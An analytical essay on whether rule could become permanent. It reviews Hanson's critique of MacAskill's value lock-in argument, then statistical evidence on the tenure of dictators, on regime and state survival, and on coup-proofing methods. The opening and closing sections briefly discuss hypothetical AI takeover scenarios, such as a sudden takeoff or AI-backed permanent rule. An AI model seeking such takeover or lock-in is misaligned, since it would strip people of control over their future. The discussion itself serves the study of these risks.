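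Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that an AI that never dies need not keep the same values or take over the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age either, but its owners keep changing it, and it decays. Hanson concludes that lock-in by takeover requires one power to keep stable values and impose them everywhere. He thinks this might happen only through a sudden takeoff, in which one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers such a takeoff unlikely. MacAskill's book allows for slower progress and many AI systems, but Hanson says it doesn't show how these would produce the same result.

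Finnveden and colleagues propose backup copies and regular resets, which would deal with part of this objection. However, software decays largely because the hardware and users around it change. An exact copy of an AI would have the same goals after a thousand years, but it might be badly suited to the world it had to govern. A ruler could prevent that by stopping the world from changing, but only if no rivals kept advancing.

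Hanson accepts that lock-in is possible. He worries that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, which MacAskill favours as a way to keep options open, could itself impose one set of values permanently.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that evidence could help answer:

- Does time in power make a ruler safer? Lock-in writers need this to be true of future rulers who have AI, while sceptics think the apparent safety of past ones may be due to selection. Studies would have to account for the advantages each ruler started with.
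- Can machines replace loyal people? The substitution argument draws on armies of human soldiers, and the lock-in argument assumes AI that reliably does what the ruler wants. During the changeover he might have to depend on both resentful soldiers and machines he couldn't yet trust.
- Do surveillance and propaganda work on a whole population? Karnofsky thinks technology has already greatly increased governments' ability to control large numbers of people. But frightened people often profess support they don't feel, so a ruler who watches everyone may still not know what they would do if he looked weak. Propaganda might change their minds, or only teach them what to say.
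- Can a ruler master succession and outside force? Caplan sees technology that solves succession, and movement towards world government, as the great dangers. 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime that wanted lasting stability would face serious obstacles, since it would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A dictator who only wanted another twenty years in power would need much less.

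## Do individual leaders grow safer the longer they rule?

The longer a leader has ruled, the less likely he is to lose power in the coming year. Bienen and van de Walle (1992) showed this in *A Proportional Hazard Model of Leadership Duration*, which covers 2,256 leaders in 167 countries. In their data, the risk falls throughout a leader's tenure, even after they adjust for traits of the leaders and their countries.

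Compounding and selection both predict this pattern, and the adjustments only partly separate them. If long-serving leaders were safer only because more of them ran rich countries, the hazard would be flat among leaders of equally rich countries, so if it still falls, wealth isn't the whole explanation. But the adjustments can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as how well leaders judge their rivals, or whether the commander of the capital's garrison owes them a favour.

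Researchers can measure a leader's competence only indirectly. *Political Leader Survival*, a working paper, uses proxies for economic and military competence and finds that both are related to how long leaders last. Under a threat of revolution, economically competent leaders actually tend to lose power sooner, although the effect depends on how many supporters a leader needs.

### How selection makes the hazard fall

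Suppose 1,000 rulers take power at the same time. Half are weak and face a constant 30% risk of losing power each year, and half are strong and face a constant 5% risk.

| Years already served | Weak rulers left | Strong rulers left | Share who fall in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 350 | 475 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 84 | 387 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 14 | 299 | 6.1% |
| 20 | Fewer than 1 | 179 | 5.1% |

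The hazard among surviving rulers falls by about two thirds in ten years, though no individual ruler has become safer. A new ruler has a 31% chance of lasting ten years, while a ruler who has already lasted ten has a 57% chance of lasting another ten. Someone who saw only these totals could easily conclude, wrongly, that a decade in power makes a ruler safer.

Suppose a researcher can't observe which rulers are strong, but can observe which have a ruling party behind them. Four fifths of the strong rulers and one fifth of the weak have one. Over ten years, the hazard falls from 10% to 5.3% among rulers with a party and from 25% to 9% among those without. It falls in both groups even though the researcher has adjusted for something correlated with strength. Bienen and van de Walle's adjusted result could have arisen in the same way.

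Selection could account for all the basic facts about dictators' tenure. If half of all dictators faced a constant 33% risk of leaving office each year and the other half a constant 8%, the median tenure would be 3.5 years, the mean 7.2, and 9% would reach 20 years, almost exactly as in Svolik's data.

But compounding could account for them almost as well. Suppose that all dictators start out alike and have the survival curve

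$$S(t) = e^{-(t/6)^{0.69}}$$

Each dictator's yearly risk then falls from about 20% after one year to 8% after twenty. The median time in power is again 3.5 years, the mean is 7.7, and 10% reach 20 years. Of every 100 dictators who reached year 20, about 19 would reach year 40 if selection were the whole explanation, and about 24 if compounding were. So few dictators last that long, and old age ends the rule of so many who do, that the historical record alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

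### Models that allow for hidden differences

Statisticians can build hidden differences into the model itself. A frailty model gives each ruler $i$ a personal multiplier $Z_i$, which nobody observes, on a hazard that has the same shape for everyone:

$$h_i(t) = Z_i \, h_0(t)$$

The researcher assumes a shape for the distribution of multipliers across rulers, then estimates its width and $h_0(t)$ together. If $h_0(t)$ still falls over time, the researcher attributes that fall to individual rulers becoming safer.

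The answer can depend heavily on the assumed form. Suppose $h_0$ stays at 10% a year and the multipliers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that many rulers are much safer than average and a few are at much higher risk. The hazard for the whole group is then $1/(10+t)$, the same curve as in the earlier example of a ruler whose own risk keeps falling. The data on tenure would therefore be the same whether every ruler became safer in that way or none did.

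If many rulers had held power several times, researchers could check whether the same person faced a similar risk of losing it each time, but few have. Researchers can instead give leaders of the same country a shared risk multiplier, which allows for hidden differences between countries but not between a ruler and his successor. Rulers who survived by luck would provide better evidence. For example, a foreign patron might prop up several weak dictators for a decade and then withdraw for reasons unrelated to them. If those dictators were then safer than newcomers who started out equally weak, time in power would have helped them.

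Svolik's 2008 study of democracies, *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, takes a simpler approach, known as a split-population model. It assumes two kinds of democracy. Consolidated ones will never revert to dictatorship. The others could revert at any time, though some of them last for decades because circumstances happen to favour them. If $\pi$ is the consolidated share and $S_u(t)$ is the survival curve of the rest, then

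$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_u(t)$$

Suppose that the cure fraction $\pi$, the share of new democracies that are consolidated, is 30%, and that the rest face a 10% yearly risk. After 20 years, 76% of the survivors are consolidated, and the hazard for the whole group has fallen from 7% to 2.4%. A democracy that has lasted 20 years is therefore probably safe, but it may just have been lucky.

Svolik found that a country's wealth, its type of executive and its authoritarian past affected whether its democracy consolidated, but only recessions affected how soon an unconsolidated democracy collapsed. A standard model would have merged the effects on consolidation with the effects on the timing of collapse.

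Apparently nobody has used this method to estimate what share of dictators are beyond overthrow. Beger, Dorff and Ward came close when they used split-population models to forecast irregular changes of leader in 2014, but they classified countries, not individual rulers, as at risk or not. The method would be harder to apply to dictators than to democracies. Every dictator dies, so the model could estimate only the share who would never be overthrown, and deaths in office would cut short many of the most informative careers. It would also be hard to distinguish a dictator who faced no risk from one who faced a 1% risk each year. Even if the model could identify a dictator who faced no risk, it wouldn't show whether he had been safe from the start or had become so.

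### How a dictator could become safer

The main causal explanation for why leaders grow safer the longer they rule comes from Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. It starts with a dictator who depends on allies and has to share power with them. No court can enforce the terms of their agreement, so each side ultimately relies on the threat of violence.

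The dictator can break the bargain quietly, for instance by giving key posts to his own men or diverting revenue that his allies expected to share. The allies see only partial signs of this. Boix and Svolik (2009) describe the same imbalance, in which the dictator can misuse what he knows and his allies can punish him only by threatening to rebel. A rebellion may fail and get the plotters killed, so the allies hold back unless the signs are bad enough, and some power grabs go unpunished.

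Each time the dictator succeeds in taking more power, a coup against him becomes less likely to succeed. His allies then have to tolerate more, which lets him take more. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship as long as the allies can credibly threaten a coup. If the dictator gains so much power that they no longer can, it becomes an established dictatorship.

Suppose a dictator needs five successful power grabs before his allies can no longer threaten him, and each attempt has a one in five chance of provoking a coup that removes him. About a third of dictators would succeed ($0.8^5 = 33\%$). Luck alone could therefore give two equally able dictators very different careers, which is how the theory explains why some last months and others decades.

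In this model, the same individual becomes safer over time, but only from his own allies. Svolik points out in his later book that established dictators still lose power in other ways, such as foreign occupation (Saddam Hussein), an uprising (Muammar Gaddafi) or natural death (Joseph Stalin). The ruler in the earlier example had a 10% yearly risk of losing power, with coups accounting for 6 percentage points. Once he was established, his risk would fall to 4% and no further, so he could expect another 25 years in power on average.

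Even an established dictator may not be entirely safe from his allies. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan with the support of Islamists, then broke with them and jailed their leading thinker, Hassan al-Turabi. His own generals removed him during mass protests in 2019, after he had ruled for 30 years. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) begin their review of research on power-sharing by claiming that no dictator is inherently secure.

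Researchers can't count hidden power grabs, but they can check whether the risk of removal by insiders falls the longer a leader rules while other risks don't. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) provides the estimates for this, with a separate yearly risk for each kind of exit, based on 773 leaders who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Removal by insiders includes coups that replace the leader but keep the regime, as well as impeachments and other legal manoeuvres. The other main group consists of rebellions, protests and coups that change the regime.

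The table shows roughly how much a leader's yearly odds of removal change each time his tenure doubles, based on their estimates. The estimates control for his age, the type of regime, the state of the economy and several other factors.

| How the leader took power | Removal by insiders | Removal by revolt or regime-changing coup |
|---|---|---|
| Through the regime's own selection process | Falls 45% | No clear change |
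| Irregularly, with the regime left in place | No clear change | No clear change |
| By overthrowing the old regime | Falls 30% | Rises 55% |

The danger from insiders falls with tenure for two of the three groups, and the danger of revolt doesn't clearly fall for any, which is roughly what Svolik's theory predicts. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because if dictators differ mainly in how well they can control their insiders, those who can't will be removed first, and that selection will produce the same pattern even if no individual leader grows safer. The two columns also don't match the theory's categories exactly, because about half of the removals in the right-hand column are regime-changing coups, which a dictator's former allies may well lead.

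Even at face value, these estimates fall short of escape velocity, which requires a ruler's total yearly risk to at least halve each time his tenure doubles. Only one of the six estimates comes close, and it covers only part of the risk those leaders face. Leaders also age while they rule, and in the same model, being ten years older raises the odds of removal by insiders by about 28%, which cancels much of the benefit of another decade in power.

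### Leaders who took power by force

How a leader came to power is also evidence of how strong he was at the outset. Sudduth and Bell argue that outsiders usually can't tell how much support a dictator has, because strong and weak ones alike hold parades and rig elections. A leader who has just overthrown a government has proved that people will fight for him, which a chosen heir hasn't done. Isabel Perón succeeded her husband as president of Argentina through the regular process and lost power in a coup less than two years later.

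Leaders who overthrew the old regime were an estimated three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who took power irregularly but left the regime in place. They were protected only against rivals who would have to defeat the leader's supporters in an open contest, not against assassins, foreign armies or their own inner circle. This protection faded after eight or nine years.

This supports the sceptics' claim that some rulers are safer than others from the start. The advantage also wears off, whereas compounding would make it grow. Sudduth and Bell suggest that this happens because the initial show of strength becomes outdated and because leaders replace the supporters who brought them to power. Fidel Castro's victory in 1959 was much better evidence of his military strength in the early 1960s than it was forty years later.

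Selection may explain some of the fading too. In the example of rulers with and without a party, the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to under 4 in ten years only because weak rulers dropped out of both groups. But selection doesn't easily explain why the danger of revolt rose for leaders who had overthrown the old regime. Selection could raise that risk only if the leaders most exposed to some other danger, such as a palace coup, had been the least exposed to revolt. For these leaders, time in power may have made revolt more likely.

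### Leaders who extended their own power

Many leaders who take office legally later change the rules so they can stay. In a self-coup, or autocoup, an incumbent unlawfully prolongs or enlarges his own power. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only attempts to extend time in office and finds 83 between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded.

Zhu expected self-coup leaders to last longer than those who had taken power in ordinary coups. But after he excluded tenures of less than 180 days, how a leader had gained power made no statistically significant difference. The type of regime mattered more. Leaders of military and personalist regimes lost power sooner than leaders of dominant-party regimes. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which appears to be another version of the same analysis, reports that self-coup leaders do last longer.

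The results may conflict because of how studies treat very short tenures. A leader who extends his term has usually survived most of it already, while a coup leader is new to power and may fall within weeks. Measuring survival from the day each seized or extended power therefore compares experienced survivors with newcomers. If the difference disappears when the shortest tenures are excluded, self-coups probably caused little of it.

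The abolition of term limits seems to offer stronger evidence. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, combined data on leaders from 1875 to 2015 with records of constitutional changes. Leaders who removed term limits had a 42% lower risk of losing office, after adjustment for regime type, economic growth, conflict and other factors. Among leaders who changed their constitutions, those who removed term limits lasted about ten years on average, compared with about two for the others.

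However, the study gives each variable a single value for a leader's whole career. A president who abolished term limits in his ninth year is treated as having abolished them in his first. His first eight years then count as evidence that the change protected him, even though he had to survive them before he could make it.

This alone can produce a very large apparent effect. Suppose all leaders face a constant 10% yearly risk, and everyone who reaches year ten abolishes term limits, which doesn't change their risk. About 37% get that far, and they last 20 years on average, compared with 4.2 years for the rest. The leaders who abolish term limits rule nearly five times as long as the others, about the same ratio as in the real data, even though abolishing them had no effect.

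One of the study's checks has a similar problem. Maboudi and colleagues find that leaders who waited longer to change their constitutions also lasted longer. They expected this because they reasoned that time in office strengthens a leader, but it would be partly true by definition, since a leader who amends the constitution in year 15 has already served 15 years. A better test would measure how long each leader lasted after the change and compare that with leaders who had served equally long by then and still faced a term limit.

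Reverse causation is also a problem. A leader who already controls his party, parliament and courts can abolish term limits more easily, and that control would help him stay in office even if he left them in place. Maboudi and colleagues recognise this and try to measure how far each leader had consolidated power. Their main measure classes a leader as "contested" if a coup, civil war or assassination removed him. That describes how his rule ended, not how strong he was when he changed the constitution. They find that the apparent benefit of altering term limits doesn't depend on this measure, but this does little to rule out reverse causation.

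Failed attempts to remove term limits add to the bias. Rivals sometimes oust a president because he is trying to stay on, as happened in Honduras in 2009. If he falls before the constitution changes, he appears in the data as a leader who left term limits in place. The leaders recorded as removing term limits are therefore mostly those who were strong enough to survive the attempt.

The results differ by type of regime. Altering term limits is associated with less than half the risk of removal in party regimes, almost three times the risk in military regimes, and no significant difference in personalist regimes. This fits Svolik's theory quite well, since officers who lose their turn at power can retaliate more easily than party officials can. However, the samples are small, and the problem of timing remains.

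Maboudi and colleagues say their overall finding challenges the common view that institutions which restrain dictators help them last. Boix and Svolik, for example, argue that parties and parliaments make dictatorships more stable even though they may constrain the dictator. Both could be right, because a rule can help a regime while shortening each leader's time in office. China's constitution, as revised under Deng Xiaoping, limited presidents to two five-year terms, and Svolik credits the limit with helping to stabilise the regime after Mao. Xi Jinping had the limit removed in 2018, which may help him stay in power but make the eventual succession more dangerous for the party.

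### Leaders who deliver less over time

Leaders seem to work less hard to keep their supporters the longer they rule. If they were becoming more vulnerable, they would presumably have to work harder. In *Political Life Cycles*, a study of 165 countries, both democracies and autocracies, from 1970 to 2019, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) found that leaders provided fewer public goods and less freedom the longer they ruled, and that private rewards such as opportunities for corruption made up a larger share of what they offered.

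In the study's own theory, leaders deliver less because they have become safer, so this need not be evidence against compounding, even though worse government gives people more reason to rebel. A new leader accepts help from anyone who offers it, and later replaces the supporters he comes to distrust. Early on, supporters know they may soon be out, so he has to reward them well. Those who survive the first rounds of replacement can expect to keep their places as long as he keeps his. They become more willing to defend him against a crowd, and he can give them less.

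The model makes this precise. Let $a_0$ be the share of potential supporters whom the leader would want to keep if he knew them well, and $q$ the chance that he identifies any one of the others in a given period. The chance that a supporter loses his place in period $t$ is

$$\rho_t = \frac{q(1-a_0)(1-q)^t}{a_0+(1-a_0)(1-q)^t}$$

If half of a ruler's supporters are worth keeping and he identifies a fifth of the others each year, a supporter's risk of being dropped is 10% in the first year, 5% after five years and 2% after ten, and it eventually approaches zero. This is a second way time alone could protect a ruler, even if he takes no power from his allies.

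The leader's own yearly risk of being deposed, though, falls only towards a minimum above zero, so he eventually loses power. In every period of the model, a random shock can make him so unpopular with his supporters that they depose him despite their loyalty. The more loyal they are, the bigger the shock has to be, but their positions are worth only a limited amount to them, and a big enough shock is always possible.

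The measured effects of time in office are small. Between a leader's first and tenth years, the total of public goods, private rewards and freedom of assembly falls by about 13% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much values vary across countries and years. Freedom of assembly alone falls by about 20% of a standard deviation. Moving from a system where leaders need relatively few supporters to one where they need many has a far larger effect.

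Melnick and colleagues also compared each leader with himself in earlier years, which removes the effect of fixed differences between leaders, including those that cause selection. Torture and restrictions on assembly still increased significantly with tenure. The other results were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Researchers can't run this check on the hazard itself, because a government's policies can change every year but most leaders fall only once.

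The best evidence that individual leaders change with time concerns how they govern, and it only indirectly suggests that they become safer. A leader might restrict assembly because his loyal supporters tolerate it, or because he has become more afraid of protests. The theory supports the first explanation, but the policy data fit either.

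## Do older regimes and states last longer?

Leaders are less likely to fall the longer they have ruled, though much of that may be selection, because weaker leaders fall early. The same may not be true of regimes and states. A leader can make himself safer in ways that weaken his regime, and a regime can outlast several leaders without growing stronger.

### Which regimes last longest

Geddes and colleagues classify dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a military regime, a group of officers who can restrain the leader has this control. In a dominant-party regime the party has it, in a monarchy the royal family does, and in a personalist regime one man does. Idi Amin was a general, but they class his rule in Uganda as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions.

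The median military or personalist regime lasts eight years, compared with 14 for all autocratic regimes. Party regimes and monarchies last much longer, about as long as a typical unbroken spell of dictatorship (roughly 23 years). About 13% of military regimes end each year, but only about 2% of monarchies do, although the figure for monarchies is based on just 19 cases.

Leaders usually fall more often than their regimes do. Rivals oust about 5% of monarchs each year, more than double the rate at which monarchies end. They oust between 16% and 20% of military rulers each year. In personalist regimes, however, leader and regime fall at similar rates. A personalist dictator has usually kept parties and the officer corps too weak to remove him, which also leaves them too weak to carry on without him.

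Personal power therefore affects leaders and regimes differently. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that concentrating power in one leader makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. One plausible reason is that a strongman can end the infighting in a junta, whereas a party already has ways to settle disputes and replace leaders, and a strongman tends to destroy them. They also find that a regime is especially likely to enter a crisis when a dictator who held great personal power dies. A party leader who keeps taking power from his colleagues may therefore stay in office longer even as he shortens his party's rule.

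These rates also reflect how willing rulers are to leave. About 69% of ousted personalist dictators suffer exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of party leaders, so personalist dictators have good reason to fight on. Force plays a part in more than 80% of the collapses of personalist regimes. Military rulers more often negotiate their exit, so their regimes are short-lived partly by choice, and a junta that refused to leave might last longer than average.

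Regime type may matter less than these comparisons imply. Knutsen and Nygård (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, find no robust difference in duration between military and single-party regimes once they account for how democratic each one is. They find that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features are the fragile ones, even after allowing for the possibility that such regimes tend to arise in unstable times. Djuve and colleagues find the same pattern over two centuries. Their estimates imply that the risk of collapse peaks at about 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale of democracy, where the odds of collapse are roughly twice those of a regime that scores 0.

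### Does age protect a regime?

The same models include a regime's age. Djuve and colleagues estimate the chance $p$ that a regime will collapse in the following year from its level of democracy and its country's income, growth and population. They add the regime's age $a$ as a control:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \dots + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 a^2 + \beta_3 a^3$$

They write that regimes are typically more fragile in their early stages, but their results tables omit all three age coefficients, so the paper gives no estimate of how much safer a regime becomes with each decade. The formula would be unreliable for very old regimes anyway, because the cubed term eventually outweighs all the others. Unless $\beta_3$ is exactly zero, the predicted risk must approach either zero or 100% as age increases, regardless of what happens to actual regimes.

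Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, draw on data from Geddes and colleagues but go back to 1900. They find that 71% of autocracies born in revolution lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest. Because few autocracies were born in revolution, a rough estimate for all autocracies is about 22%.

If regimes with a median life of 14 years faced a constant risk of ending, 23% would reach year 30. If their risk fell with age as steeply as it does for leaders in Svolik's data, 31% would. The actual share is very close to 23%, which suggests that regimes become little safer between their second and fourth decades. But the two studies cover different periods, and the result is sensitive to this. If the median since 1900 were 11 years instead of 14, the change in risk with age would be much more similar for regimes and leaders.

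### Regimes born in revolution

A regime's origins seem to matter much more than its age. Levitsky and Way identify 20 regimes since 1900 that began with a social revolution. In each, a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old regime by force, the old army and police collapsed or withdrew, and the new rulers began transforming society. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and Mexico's 85, and those in China, Cuba and Vietnam are still in power. In a given year, revolutionary regimes were about a fifth as likely to collapse as other autocracies, and less than half as likely as other party regimes. The difference remains after adjusting for income, growth, oil wealth and type of regime.

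Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the wars that revolutions provoke. The new rulers seize property, attack religious or ethnic institutions, or try to spread the revolution abroad, and their enemies fight back. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to civil or foreign war. Rulers who survived these wars usually had colleagues who stayed united in a crisis, and an army they had built themselves and controlled through the party. The fighting also gave them the means to destroy landowners, rival parties and others who might have organised opposition. Stalin purged 90% of his top military officials in 1937 and 1938, and the army didn't move against him. Only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to their own soldiers, and both had toned down their programmes early to avoid conflict.

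Differences in origin can make age look protective when it isn't. Suppose that 6% of new regimes are revolutionary and face a constant 1.1% risk of collapse each year, while the rest face a constant 5.5% risk. These rates match the share of each group that reached 30 years. After 60 years, nearly half of the surviving regimes are revolutionary, so the average yearly risk has dropped from 5.2% to 3.3% even though no regime has become safer.

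War may also have filtered out weak revolutionary regimes instead of strengthening the others. Romanian troops destroyed Hungary's revolutionary regime in 1919 after a few months, and foreign armies also ended those in Cambodia and Afghanistan. The 71% figure appears to leave out Hungary and a similarly brief revolutionary government in Finland. Including them would lower it to about 65%, still far above the share for other regimes.

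Levitsky and Way argue against the broader idea that revolutionary regimes had some hidden advantage from the start. They point out that revolutions happen where states are weak or have lost wars, which should make the next regime more fragile. This is a good answer about the country, but it doesn't cover the movement that took power. A party able to win a civil war may have been unusually disciplined before the war began. Either way, these regimes owed their strength to the struggle for power and its aftermath, not to a gradual build-up over decades of rule.

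Some of that strength also fades. Levitsky and Way think that unity among the leaders erodes first, as the founders die and the threats they faced recede. The willingness to use large-scale violence against crowds declines too. Soviet leaders used such violence much less from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died, and in the late 1980s they struggled to get the armed services to suppress protests. Surveillance and party control of the army last longer, and China's surveillance capacity has grown.

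### Regimes fall in waves

A regime's chances of survival also depend on when it exists. Djuve and colleagues used a statistical model to find the years in which the worldwide rate of regime collapse shifted. They tested two to five shifts, and four fitted the data best. Regimes collapsed often from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995. They collapsed less often between those periods and from 1995 until the data ended in 2016.

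Coups, uprisings and other ways of ending a regime have each had their own peaks. Wars between states ended the most regimes in the Napoleonic era and the 1940s, while reforms led by rulers peaked in the 1820s, the 1860s and around the end of the Cold War.

A forecast based on a calm period can therefore go badly wrong. Someone in 1913 who assumed that 3% of regimes would fall each year, the middle of the range since 1880, would have expected 40% to survive another 30 years. If the risk had instead risen to 8% a year, only 8% would have survived that long. The Romanov, Habsburg, Hohenzollern and Ottoman dynasties, some of which had ruled for centuries, all lost their thrones within ten years.

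Having many regimes in the data doesn't solve this problem, because many of them fell together for the same reasons, such as a world war or the loss of a superpower's support. Two centuries of history include only one completed calm period to use in predicting when another will end.

Waves also make it harder to judge the effect of new technology. Digital surveillance spread during the calm period that began in 1995. A researcher who compared dictatorships before and after they adopted it might credit the technology with stability that nearly all regimes enjoyed. A better test would compare dictatorships with and without the technology in the same years. Djuve and colleagues do something similar for income and democracy by giving each year its own baseline risk.

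### States that became more fragile

Evidence suggests that states, unlike leaders, become more vulnerable as they age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) used the lifespans of premodern states to calculate how their risk of ending changed with age, applying methods used to study death in ageing humans. A Washington State University press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, gives the sample as 324 states across five millennia.

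A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. In humans, the risk of dying keeps rising, doubling every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. The pattern for states was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, where dynasties rarely lasted beyond about 300 years.

Selection can't explain the rise, because it pushes the average risk down. The rise therefore suggests that individual states were becoming more fragile. Selection could explain why the risk later levelled off, since each state might have kept weakening while the most fragile ones dropped out.

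Scheffer and colleagues distinguish the events that end a state, such as conquest, coups and droughts, from whatever makes it unable to withstand them. They suggest that states may gradually exhaust their environment, become more unequal and complex, or develop institutions that let an elite take wealth from everyone else. This would support Hanson's idea that governments rot. But a curve of risk against age can't show which, if any, of these explanations is right.

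The records may be misleading. Historians often know only roughly when an ancient state began, and they can disagree about when one ended. The Roman Empire fell in 476 or in 1453, depending on whether its eastern half counts. Errors of a few decades would blur the curve but wouldn't create a two-century rise. States missing from the records could create one.

Gaps in the historical record could produce the same pattern that Scheffer and colleagues found, even if states did not age. Suppose that every state faced a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year, and that historians knew of all the states that lasted at least 200 years, half of those that lasted 100, a quarter of those that lasted 50, and so on. Among the known states, the risk would appear to be 0.16% at year 50 and 0.28% at year 100, then reach 0.5% at year 200 and stay there. The Chinese results are somewhat reassuring, since Chinese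 historians also recorded short-lived dynasties such as the Qin, which ruled for only 15 years.

The problem with China is different, because a dynasty is closer to a regime than to a state. When one dynasty replaced another, the ruling family changed, but much of the territory and administration often remained. The study therefore mixes the ageing of states with the ageing of regimes.

Modern states also differ greatly from premodern kingdoms, because they have mass education, industrial economies and borders that other countries mostly recognise. Scheffer argues that the old mechanisms still matter, because perceived unfairness and scarcity can drive discontent and violence. That is plausible, but most of today's states are less than a century old, so we can't yet tell whether their risk rises over two centuries.

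Even if a state's risk of ending levels off with age, the state is far from permanent. If the risk settled at 0.5% a year, a state that had reached year 200 would have a 61% chance of lasting another century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years.

### Which of these permanent rule depends on

The argument that AI-backed rule could be permanent begins with leaders. In MacAskill's example, a group in power secures its first ten years and uses them to secure the next twenty. Evidence about individual leaders applies to that stage, and it gives the strongest support to the idea that holding power makes it easier to keep.

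Unless technology keeps them alive, leaders die within a few decades. After that, permanent rule depends on a regime that hands power to successors who will preserve it, and on a state that nobody conquers or breaks up. The evidence on regimes and states is less encouraging for a would-be permanent ruler. Age gives regimes little clear protection, and revolutionary regimes lose some of the unity that made them strong. Premodern states seem to have become more fragile over their first two centuries. A world government would face no foreign conquerors, but inequality, environmental damage and growing complexity could still weaken it from within.

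If an AI kept pursuing a ruler's goals after his death, or a treatment kept him alive indefinitely, the leader and the regime would be harder to tell apart. The closest historical comparison is a personalist dictatorship, which typically lasts about as long as its leader keeps power. The comparison is loose because those dictators were mortal and relied on people who could desert them. If AI removed both weaknesses, the short lives of past personalist regimes would be a poor guide to how long such a ruler could last. A ruler who could live forever but still relied on other people could lose power to them.

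## How rulers protect themselves from coups, and at what cost

Insiders removed at least 45% of the dictators in Svolik's data, so a ruler who wants to last must protect himself above all from his own officers and ministers. The standard list of coup attempts comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper that uses the list, counts 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded.

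If $a$ is the yearly chance of an attempt and $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is roughly

$$h_{\text{coup}} = a \times q$$

Coup-proofing can lower $a$ or $q$, but some methods lower one while raising the other. For example, a measure that cut $q$ from 50% to 30% would still protect the ruler if it provoked more attempts, as long as $a$ rose by less than two thirds.

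### Purges and rotation

Dismissing a powerful officer removes a possible plotter but also gives him a reason to act at once. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf. Within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over the main state buildings.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks when a ruler can get away with a purge. In her model, plotters have a chance $p_1$ of succeeding now and would have a chance $p_2$ later. A purge of size $c$ takes time to work, and cuts their later chance to $p_2/(1+c)$. They will put up with it if waiting leaves them no worse off than striking now, so the largest safe purge is

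$$c^* = \frac{p_2}{p_1} - 1$$

Suppose a coup would have a 10% chance of succeeding today but a 40% chance in a few years. The ruler can purge his rivals until their later chance is also 10%, which makes their temporary weakness last. This is a small version of the lock-in argument. Purging further would provoke a coup, and if his rivals are already as strong as they will ever be, no purge is safe.

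Sudduth tested this on 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, using news reports to identify purges of officers and security ministers. She found purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Rulers who had just taken power in a coup were unusually safe from another one for about three years, and unusually likely to purge for about six. Other new rulers faced a high coup risk at first and purged least during that time. Rulers also purged more, and dismissed more senior officers, when their estimated coup risk was below the usual level for their country. Her dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (written as Jun Koga), argues that a failed coup gives the ruler a similar opportunity to purge.

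These results explain when rulers purge but don't show whether purging works. The political scientists Bove and Rivera find that purges of insiders raise the risk of a coup. Many rulers may misjudge when to purge, as Sharif did. Or they may purge because they have heard of a plot, which would make purges look more dangerous than they are.

A milder method is to rotate officials between posts. Muammar Gaddafi often moved Libya's commanders without warning, which gave them little time to build a following. Rotation's effect on coups is hard to measure, partly because it isn't always clear whether an official's new post is a reward, a punishment or neither, as Baturo and Olar point out.

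### Relatives and loyalists

A ruler can also give sensitive posts to relatives, members of his own ethnic group, or others who would fall with him. Jin (2024) argues in *Coup-proofing* that loyal civilians at the interior and defence ministries make coups harder to organise and help defeat those that happen. In Gabon, forces that normally answer to the interior minister helped put down a coup attempt in 2019. Four years later, the head of the Republican Guard overthrew President Ali Bongo, reportedly his cousin. Relatives can be dangerous because they are trusted with troops and have a plausible claim to rule. Hafez al-Assad of Syria had to purge officers loyal to his brother Rifaat.

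Most of the evidence for this method comes from such cases. They suggest that appointing loyalists can make coup attempts less frequent and less likely to succeed, but they don't show by how much.

### Rival armed forces and secret police

The most studied method is counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militias or militarised police outside the regular army's command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but no less common. Her data, described in *6+1 Questions* (2021), cover the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years.

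She also examined 16 coup attempts in detail to find out why counterbalancing works. Rival forces make it harder for commanders to plot together, but the willingness of those forces to fight seems to matter more. A new junta might well disband the old ruler's guard, so the guards have a reason to resist even if the coup seems to be going well.

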